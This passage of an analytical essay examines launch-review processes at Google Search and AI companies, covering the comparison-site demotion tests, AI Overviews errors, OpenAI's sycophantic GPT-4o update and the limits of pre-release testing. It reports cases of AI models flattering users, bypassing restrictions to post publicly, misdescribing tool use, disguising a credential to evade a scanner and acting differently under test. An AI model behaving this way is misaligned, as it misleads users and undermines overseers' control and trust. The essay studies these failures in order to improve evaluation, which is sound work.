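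Suppose a new version shows a helpline to 100 more people in crisis and to 500 more people who are looking for music. The new version makes more errors in total, but reviewers could still approve it because an unnecessary phone number does little harm, while a missing one could lead to someone's death. The IS score would hardly help them decide, since such queries are a tiny share of all searches.

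Discretion makes decisions less consistent, because two groups of reviewers can disagree about the same evidence. It also lets reviewers be stricter with results they don't like. If a change makes no difference, its first test will look slightly good about half the time. If reviewers accept a good result but order another test after a bad one, which may seem sensible to them each time, the chance of ending with a good result rises to 75 percent. If they order a third test after two bad results, it rises to about 88 percent.

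Outsiders also can't easily hold reviewers to account, because Google doesn't publish the changes it rejects or explain how it settles conflicting results. It does keep launch reports, and FTC staff used them to reconstruct some decisions years later.

When reviewers overrule raters, users or expert testers, as OpenAI overruled its expert testers before a ChatGPT update in 2025, they could record their reasons and later check who was right. If Google overruled its raters 20 times in a year, for example, and longer experiments supported the raters in 15 of those cases, its reviewers should overrule them less often.

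Some tests should be blocking checks, where failing one stops the launch whatever the other results are. For example, no improvement in ranking can make up for a change that exposes people's private searches.

### The demotion of comparison-shopping sites

Discretion is hardest to trust when a decision benefits the reviewers' own company. In 2006 and 2007, Google tested ways to demote comparison-shopping sites such as BizRate and NexTag, which list products from many shops. These sites competed with Google's own shopping search. FTC staff described the tests in a long footnote, using Google's internal documents:

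| Attempt | What Google did with comparison sites | Rating instructions | Result with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved a list of them out of the top ten | Old | "Moderate losses" when a shop's page for a single product replaced them |
| 2 | Moved them down, but not below sites of a certain relevance | Old | Failed again |
| 3 | Kept one in the top five if it was already there and demoted others aggressively | Old | Slightly negative |
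| 4 | Demoted them so that sometimes none stayed in the top ten | New | "Solidly negative" |
| 5 | Left the top two alone and demoted any others in the top ten | New | Slightly positive |

The raters had understandable reasons for disliking the early versions. Someone at Google noted that comparison pages were "decently good results" that loaded quickly, rarely broke and gave people several products to choose from. The pages that replaced them were sometimes off topic or failed to load.

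After the first three attempts, Google changed the instructions. Raters had been comparing two lists and judging which result was more relevant in each position. Google now asked them to consider the variety and usefulness of each list as a whole, and told them that two very similar results might be no more valuable than one.

FTC staff concluded that Google changed the criteria "to try to get positive results". Even under the new instructions, raters disliked the fourth version, which kept the stronger demotion. Google got a positive result only after it also made the demotion milder. FTC staff reported no test of the milder version under the old instructions, so it's unclear whether it needed the new ones to pass. Google launched the milder version at one data center in July 2007 and apparently at the rest that December.

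There was a good argument for the new instructions, because a change meant to add variety needs a test that can detect variety, as the [olympics] example showed. But Google chose this test after others had gone badly, and told raters to discount the repetition that its change reduced. It would have been fairer to have separate groups of raters judge the final version under each set of instructions, using new queries. If the change had won only under the new instructions, reviewers would at least have known that their decision depended on a new definition of a good result.

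When the memo leaked in 2015, Danny Sullivan, a journalist who later joined Google, called the episode "alarming" in MarTech's *FTC Report*. Google told him that comparison sites had been dominating product searches in 2007 and were often of low quality. It considered even the good ones a problem because people who clicked a search result landed on another list of results. Google said it had wanted to improve this experience, not promote its own shopping results, and had kept a mix that raters liked. The change applied only to English searches in the United States.

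The final version fits this explanation fairly well, since it left two comparison sites in place. But Google's complaint about landing on another list could also apply to its own shopping search. According to FTC staff, Google automatically placed Product Search above rival comparison sites when its algorithms found those sites relevant, without comparing the quality of their results. Google gave the staff some evidence that it had stopped doing this in December 2010.

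FTC staff recommended against suing Google for favoring its own services and demoting competitors, though they called it "a close call." But they recommended a complaint over other conduct, including Google's use of content from competing websites. Luu, an engineer who reviewed a fuller set of the papers, writes that the agency's economists wanted to drop the investigation altogether.

The FTC closed the investigation on January 3, 2013, according to Crane's *After Search Neutrality*. In their closing statement, the FTC's commissioners acknowledged that Google had moved all but one or two comparison sites off the first page for shopping queries. They said this could reasonably be seen as an improvement because users got a greater variety of websites. They also cited click data as a sign that users had benefited, but those data concerned content from Google's own services, not the demotion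 of comparison sites.

In *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, Lipscomb (2021) defended Google after more of the documents became public. She emphasized that all five commissioners had voted to close the case and that FTC staff had opposed a lawsuit over the design of Search. She didn't address the raters. The commissioners were deciding whether to bring an antitrust case, so their vote doesn't settle whether Google tested the change fairly.

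### When a company wants more searches

A company can also influence its reviewers by giving them a target. In February 2019, Fisher and Dischler told Ben Gomes, the head of Search, that the Ads team had declared an internal emergency because revenue was falling short of its forecast (*search revenue code yellow*, 2019). Dischler, one of the Ads leaders behind the decision, listed slow query growth as the first of three causes. He wanted Search and the Chrome browser team each to put someone in charge of finding out why.

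Dischler also wrote that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue, so he told the recipients not to share the message widely. That may have shielded engineers from the pressure, but the people who ran Search were still exposed to it.

*Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019) continues an argument about growth targets that had already lasted several days. Finance staff wanted Search to aim for more daily users in Germany and the United States, and one draft of the company's goals included a 2 percent increase in commercial queries. Shashi Thakur objected that he had no way to produce a precise number of users. He added that Google's founders had separated search from ads for a good reason.

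Thakur compared Search to a mall where each store is a task and each product someone looks at is a query. His team wanted people to find things faster in each store so that they would come back to the mall more often, but in the short term they might look at fewer products. A change that helps users could therefore reduce queries at first and count against the target.

To get around this, Nick Fox suggested that Search count its efforts to increase commercial queries, provided they were reasonable and did well on other measures, but leave out improvements that made searches more efficient. Thakur replied, "It is the same product and the same user, right?" His objection is sound, because if one launch raised queries by 1 percent and another lowered them by 1 percent, Fox's method would show growth of 1 percent when there was none. Staff would also have more reason to work on the first kind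 of change than the second.

Google removed the number from its company goals because, according to Thakur, a colleague feared it would leak and raise investors' expectations, not because of Thakur's argument. He still wanted an internal goal that included query growth.

On February 6, Gomes wrote that it was good to aspire to more queries and users, but that Search was "getting too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". He was willing to help investigate lost queries, but not lost revenue. He added that Google could easily increase queries in "user negative ways", such as by turning off spelling correction, according to Search Engine Land.

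Google's answer to these emails came mainly from Gomes, who testified at the antitrust trial that he had been describing "things we would never do". He also said, "I did not care for queries as a metric", according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The emergency ended in March 2019, and Google then created a measure based on groups of queries. If this measure counts three attempts to find a tax deadline as one group, a change that helps people find it on the first attempt would no longer look like a loss.

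The emails are good evidence that the people who ran Search were under pressure, since they had no obvious reason to invent it in private. But the emails don't show that Google approved a worse ranking to get more queries. Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads* quotes an April 2019 slide on which Google's staff described a "strong separation between Ads and Search" but also said the two were "working together to recapture this commercial intent". Recapturing commercial intent could mean making people search more than they need to, or making Search better for shopping. About a year later, Gomes left his position, and Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run Google's advertising business during the emergency, became head of Search.

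## Two AI launches that passed similar checks and failed in use

Google developed most of these checks for ranked lists of links. In May 2024, it launched a feature that writes its own answers, after running similar tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT after a comparable review. The evidence looked good before both launches, but within days of each one, users were sharing answers that embarrassed the company responsible.

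### What Google tested before launching AI Overviews

At its developer conference in May 2024, Google announced it would bring AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. An Overview appears above the links and draws on pages that Google's ranking systems find. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots in which Google suggested eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

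Liz Reid, the head of Search, responded later that month in Google's *AI Overviews*. She said Google had tested the feature extensively, through red-teaming (deliberately trying to make it give bad answers), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a proportion of search traffic. The last two closely resemble the query set and the live experiment that a ranking change goes through.

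Reid blamed most of the bad answers on unusual queries. Almost nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few websites had addressed the question seriously. One of the only pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the model had misread a page. Reid added that many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

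The rarity of the query explains the advice to eat rocks better than the advice to put glue on pizza. Many people must have wondered why the cheese slides off their pizza, so the main problem with the glue answer was its source, a joke on a forum. Such a joke does little harm on an ordinary results page, because readers can see where it comes from and what others replied. An Overview removes those clues and puts the joke at the top of the page as Google's answer. A forum page that raters had reasonably judged useful could therefore become a bad source once a model summarized it.

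### Why typical queries didn't reveal the problem

Suppose one query in 100,000 produces an absurd Overview, and Google tests the feature on 15,000 random queries, the number in Nayak's example. The chance that the sample includes at least one absurd answer is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^15,000 = 0.14

Google would miss the problem 86 percent of the time. Even if a rater saw one such answer and gave it 0 points instead of 100, the average would fall by less than 0.01 points, far too little to notice.

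A live experiment covers many more queries. If the test group made a million a day, about ten would get absurd answers. But in the logs, someone who laughs at the answer and closes the page can look just like someone who found what they wanted, so Google could have recorded these failures without noticing them.

If one in 100,000 Overviews were absurd and Google showed them on a billion searches a day, it would produce 10,000 absurd answers daily, and a few people could make some of them famous. A launch also changes what people search for. Reid said Google had seen nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and no sample of earlier queries could have contained those. Red-teamers try to anticipate such searches, but they could have caught the answer about eating rocks only if one of them had thought to ask about it.

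### What Google changed

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries, drew less on satirical and humorous content, and limited its use of forum posts where they could mislead people. It also stopped showing AI Overviews for some queries where they weren't helping, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health queries. It already tried not to show them for hard news.

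These fixes narrowed the feature, much as an engineer could stop applying the current-year rule to history queries. Reid announced no changes to the tests. Google did not add examples of AI Overviews to the rater guidelines until September 2025, about sixteen months after the launch.

To put the problem in proportion, Reid also said that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. But those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure leaves out answers that are merely wrong. It also counts each query once, whether one person or a million people asked it.

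On accuracy, Reid said only that Overviews were on par with featured snippets, the extracts Google had long shown above its links. That comparison is a sensible launch test, but it isn't very reassuring without the snippets' error rate.

She also claimed that people were more satisfied with their results when they had Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen that found no increase in satisfaction. In that experiment, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and increased searches without any click by 33 percent. Google may have measured satisfaction differently or studied different queries, but it didn't publish its data, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement.

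### How accurate the answers have become

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells AI tools, to measure how often Overviews are right. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, as reprinted in the Miami Herald, Oumi tested 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google replaced Gemini 2, the model behind Overviews, with Gemini 3. The searches came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test AI models. Overviews were accurate 85 percent of the time in October and 91 percent in February.

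A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb (2026) replied in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Gemini models score within about 3 percent of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers. Both models were also tested on the same questions, so errors in the questions can't easily explain the improvement. But Google is right that an error rate on hard questions doesn't apply to all searches.

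The newspaper's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is less convincing. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an Overview. When Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026, only 13.7 percent produced one. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour.

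People can catch a wrong answer by checking its sources, but only if the sources contain what the Overview claims. Three studies measured this, including Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*:

| Study | Questions | Who or what judged the claims | Claims that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 1,609 hard factual questions | Oumi's own AI model | 67 percent |
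| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | A general language model | 89 percent |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | An earlier Oumi model, corrected for its errors | About 57 percent |

These figures can't show whether Overviews got better or worse, because the questions and the judges both differ. The choice of judge can change the result a lot. When people checked 100 statements for Agnoli and colleagues, they disagreed with the Oumi model on 19, and in 16 of those they found support that the model had missed. Before the researchers corrected for this, their figure was only 47 percent.

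In Oumi's test, more than half of the correct answers in February contained at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support, though an unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi could compare the two Gemini models directly on just 158 questions. Wrong answers fell from 11 to 6 percent, a difference of only about eight answers, which could be luck. But fully supported answers fell from 52 to 38 percent. If that pattern held more widely, Google's reviewers would have had to choose between a model that was right more often and one whose answers people could check more easily.

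Overviews also weaken two things that Google's ranking tests depend on. The first is the link between good rankings and good sources. Reid said Overviews only show information that top web results back up, but Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of the websites Overviews cite don't appear on the first page of results. Those websites were more credible on average than the first-page ones, so citing them isn't necessarily bad. But raters who approve a ranking haven't approved everything an Overview will draw on.

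Google also loses much of the benefit of stored ratings, because it may write a different Overview if someone repeats a search seconds later, and a good rating for the first doesn't show that the second is good.

### Health questions are not rare

Some of the most serious errors have been in answers to common questions. Search Engine Journal describes a January 2026 investigation by *The Guardian*, which found an Overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. An expert from Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another Overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which it isn't.

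Google told the newspaper that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It also repeated that Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets.

Even so, Google removed the Overviews for some searches about normal liver test results. According to Gizmodo, the summaries gave many numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with liver disease might have concluded that they were healthy. Storyboard18 reports that reworded versions of these searches still produced Overviews at first, though checks a few hours later found none. Reid had said in 2024 that Google doesn't simply fix queries one by one. That is a good principle because a fix for one query can miss reworded versions of it, but this case shows that it is hard to follow under pressure.

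Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower topic more systematically in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They submitted 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and had people judge the answers. Overviews were relevant 97 percent of the time, but only 11 percent included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. Some questions don't need one, but the result still resembles Google's experience with content farms, whose pages did well on relevance and badly on a quality Google wasn't yet measuring.

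When an Overview and a featured snippet appeared together, they were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases. This makes Google's usual comparison of their error rates less reassuring. The two features could have identical error rates and still give opposite answers about whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

Agnoli and colleagues carried out the most recent of these audits in September 2026. They used questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed with doctors. For each question, the doctors listed what a good answer should include and avoid. An Overview appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions, and the researchers used a language model to compare each Overview with the doctors' list. The model's judgments matched those of doctors about as well as doctors' judgments matched one another.

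On 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9 percent of Overviews sent people to care with the right urgency. On 2,065 questions, the doctors had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the Overviews on those questions made such a claim. For example, a doctor might warn against advice to check blood levels only every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

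The same audit also checked more generally whether answers contained anything factually incorrect, and 93.4 percent of the Overviews checked this way passed. But 28 percent of those that passed made a claim the doctors had specifically warned against. A launch test with only the general question would have produced excellent results. Raters who are not doctors would probably be even worse at spotting such claims, unless Google gave them a similar list.

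The audit's typical question was 31 words long, much longer than most searches, and the doctors had written their lists for chatbots, which give fuller answers. These limitations probably explain part of the low completeness score, 21.6 percent of the available points. They explain the harmful claims less well, since a short answer has less room for them.

None of these studies measures how many people were harmed. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that nobody outside the platforms can, because no outside record exists when AI guidance hurts someone and users have no way to report it. Google can't easily count these people either, because a patient who gives up high-fat foods after reading an Overview produces the same data in a live experiment as one who reads good advice.

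### How OpenAI approved a sycophantic model

OpenAI's failure involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. After an update in April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) came out on May 2, a week after the launch, and describes the review in considerable detail:

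| OpenAI's check | What it covered | Closest step in Search | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Ratings on a query set | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, while raters have written standards for misleading pages |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model behaves when experienced staff use it | Side-by-side experiment | A few insiders give their impressions, while raters compare two versions under public guidelines |
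| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Blocking checks | OpenAI tracked deception and false claims, but mostly didn't block launches over them |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and usage | Live experiment | Users give opinions as well as clicks, and may reward an answer for praising them |
| Decision to launch | All of the above | Launch review | OpenAI replaces a whole model, while Google can often narrow a single ranking rule |

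The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and objected that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and flattered users too much.

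OpenAI said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But according to three employees, the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal objection. However, OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, and former employees may remember it as clearer than it was.

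Choosing the winner by A/B test may have made the problem worse. If several versions are equally useful and users like flattery, the most flattering version will tend to win. The engineer who tries 20 versions of a ranking rule runs a similar risk, but her winner may have scored best by chance, whereas OpenAI's method would reliably favor sycophancy.

Whether people return each day is also a better measure for a search engine than for a chatbot. People return to a search engine because it finds what they need. They may return to a chatbot for that reason or because it says their ideas are brilliant. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a monthlong study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use harms people, since lonely people may use ChatGPT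 more, but it does show that heavy use isn't a reliable sign of well-being.

### How good changes can combine badly

OpenAI trains an update by having the model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

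A made-up example shows how this can happen. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs give them 5 and 9. Three separate changes each move 10 percent of the total weight from the main signal to the thumbs:

| Weight of the main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent (before the update) | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 70 percent (one change) | 7.1 | 6.2 |
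| 60 percent (two changes) | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 50 percent (all three) | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The model learns to flatter when all three changes are made together, but an engineer who tests each change separately will find that it still learns to be frank.

Google may launch two ranking changes that it has hardly tested together. OpenAI did test its changes together, by combining them into one model before the final evaluations and the A/B test. It missed the model's sycophancy because none of its launch evaluations measured it and sycophancy improved the A/B test results.

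Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler cause than OpenAI did. They report that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its post, written only days after the launch, and said that each of several changes "may have played a part". The later account had more time behind it and draws on more people, but the two agree on the basic problem.

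### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Vocal users complained immediately. One asked whether a cafe that served soggy cereal was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't acceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

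The test group may have liked the model that these users hated because people in an A/B test judge one answer at a time, and a compliment can be pleasant the first time. After the launch, people could compare answers and discover that ChatGPT had called many of them geniuses. The loudest critics may also have been unusual. An average can stay positive when most users like a change slightly and a minority strongly dislike it.

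The mistake did more harm because OpenAI went from a small test to all of ChatGPT's users in less than two days. A slower release might have produced the same complaints from far fewer people, but if OpenAI had checked only the numbers at each stage, users could still have appeared happy.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the restored version, GG, was sycophantic too, although OpenAI had described it as more balanced. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. If sycophancy contributed to them, the more important failure was launching the versions before HH.

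### What OpenAI promised, and what happened next

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised six broader reforms:

- Treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Sometimes let volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
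- Give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
- Improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Check more carefully whether models follow its published principles for their behavior.
- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first reform would have changed the April decision, because the testers' concerns alone could have stopped the launch. But a team that objected to every update would also have objected to this one, so one correct warning doesn't show how much weight the testers' opinion deserves.

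Some evidence suggests that the models improved. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it had trouble recognizing harmful patterns over long conversations. These results suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but they don't show whether it had kept its promise to let a behavioral concern block a launch with good metrics.

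The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Google's Search staff had argued over a similar target in 2019. A target like this makes it harder to reject a model that people return to every day, even though it doesn't require anyone to approve a sycophantic one.

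### Why the two failures need different tests

A larger test would have helped Google more than OpenAI. If one query in 100,000 produces an absurd Overview, a million queries will produce about ten, and people who read all the answers will find them. But if 55 percent of users prefer a flattering model, testing it on a million users instead of 10,000 will only make OpenAI more confident that it should launch. Clickbait creates the same problem in Search.

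OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy separately from how much users liked the answers. For example, it could have given the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own idea and sometimes as a stranger's. If the model praised the plan more when it was the user's, that would be evidence of sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The contrast isn't complete, because a common fault may seriously harm only a small share of users. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these signs, but such users may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. An A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven of them, far too few to affect the average, but ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include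 about 560,000.

Google's later problems with health answers also look more like OpenAI's failure than like the answer about eating rocks. People often ask what a normal liver test result is, so a sample of typical queries could easily include it. But a rater without medical training might approve a clear, relevant answer that links to good sources, and a worried user might be glad to read that their numbers look normal.

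## Whether the process can be used to approve AI model updates

Google developed its process for a product that is unusually easy to test. Five things are largely true of a change to Search:

1. A trial on a few users does little harm, and Google can undo it.
2. Raters can usually recognize a good result.
3. The system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.
4. The queries in the test resemble the ones people type.
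5. The change can't do serious harm before it launches.

At worst, the current-year rule shows some people an outdated page for a few days before Google turns it off. Raters can spot an outdated page by checking its date. The ranking formula gives a rater the same list it would give a taxpayer making the same search. The test queries come from real searches, and only engineers and raters see the reordered links before the live experiment.

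Suppose instead that a company wants to replace the model behind a chatbot that answers tax questions and also fills in and submits tax forms. The chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day. The five conditions hold much better for answering questions than for filling in and submitting forms.

### Harm that a small trial can't contain

If the company gives the new model to 0.1 percent of users, those users will have about 10,000 conversations a day. If one in 5,000 includes harmful advice, two people a day will get such advice until the company switches back to the old model. A ranking experiment exposes users to similar harm. But if the new model also files forms for users, switching back won't recall a false tax return it has already filed.

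An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also affect people outside the test group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, got around restrictions meant to keep it from outside services, and submitted its method to a public code repository.

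OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Publishing a useful method did little damage, but closing the submission would also have come too late if the model had published a password.

Even a reversible change can do lasting harm if nobody notices the problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks on changes, then releases them to small "canary" groups before releasing them more widely. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs got past these checks in August 2025.

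One of them, introduced on August 5, sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Suppose those requests were 10 percentage points more likely to get a bad answer. The overall failure rate would then rise by only 0.08 points. If 20 percent of answers were already unsatisfactory, the rule of thumb for live experiments gives:

n = 16 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.0008² = 4 million requests per group

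A small canary group would probably miss that. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message during the period. Some had many, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. An average over all requests doesn't show that some users were affected much more than others.

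Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It deployed a fix on September 4, a month after the bug appeared. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read conversations, slowed the search. Those rules protect users, so a company that keeps such rules needs another way to find bad answers, such as asking users to submit them.

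### Whether people can recognize a good answer

A rater comparing two fluent explanations of a tax deduction may not know which is right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check answers that a language model wrote before and after it was trained on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong ones more often. If a company uses human preference both to train its models and to approve them, a model's ratings can rise because raters are making more mistakes.

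The problem depends partly on who judges the answers. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Google's raters judge results for other people's queries, so any flattery wouldn't be aimed at them. The tax company could ask users whether an answer addressed their question, and have other people with tax training judge whether it was correct.

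Raters evaluating agents may have to judge how the model did the work as well as the result. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.1 model sometimes used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The user might get the right result with a false account of where it came from, and a rater who saw only the answer would have no reason to object.

In another case, OpenAI's long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while its program ran. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole does not. A rater would therefore need to see the full record of the model's actions, which may cover days of work.

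Language models can help people read such records, but they have the same weaknesses here as they do as raters. When Anthropic investigated a bug that human and automated reviewers had missed, it gave two of its models the faulty code and the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. The results would then be misleading even with perfect raters and a very large sample.

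OpenAI has measured how often its models can tell a test from real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's answer, and has the new model write its own answer. When asked to classify examples, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of these replays as tests, about the same as the 5.4 percent of real conversations it mistook for tests. For traditional evaluations, which consist mostly of made-up examples, the figure was almost 100 percent.

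This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 behaved better in the traditional evaluations, because a model can recognize a test and still answer as it otherwise would. But a company can't assume that a model will do so, so good results on tests that a model can easily identify deserve less weight.

OpenAI also looks for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. That works only while models write down what they are thinking, and training can teach them to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended hiding this reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that a model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI also recommended tracking whether models recognize when they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

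Software can behave differently under test without recognizing that it is being tested. In 2025, one of several bugs at Anthropic sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word. Whether the bug appeared depended on what other operations ran nearby and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

### How well a test sample can predict use

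Replaying conversations is the closest equivalent to Google's query set, but judging the results takes more work because stored ratings can't be reused for newly written answers.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well replays predict what happens after a launch. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in replayed conversations, and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

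When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison, the replays were right 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. OpenAI was using the older tests in launch decisions, though their predictions were little better than chance. They are still useful for a different purpose, checking how a model handles difficult requests.

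The researchers also compared the replays with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. The replays were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, but a reviewer doesn't know before the launch which categories those will be.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator trick. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real one, including in their tools. The researchers estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

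The tax company would have other problems. The study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and people with tax questions often attach their pay slips. The researchers also used the same AI graders before and after launch. If a grader misses a kind of flattery, it will undercount it both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

A larger problem is that a clean test can't rule out rare failures. Suppose the company replays 15,000 conversations, the size of the query set in Nayak's example, and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^15,000. Setting this at 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

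(1 − p)^15,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / 15,000 = 1 in 5,000

With 10 million conversations a day, up to 2,000 could go seriously wrong. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. If the graders catch only half of the errors, the upper limit doubles to 4,000.

More replays help, up to a point. OpenAI says its method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each conversation contained one message, a failure at that rate would occur 50 times a day. The company would need to find no such failures in 600,000 messages to rule out a higher rate. It has to search deliberately for rarer errors that are very harmful, or prevent the model from taking the harmful action.

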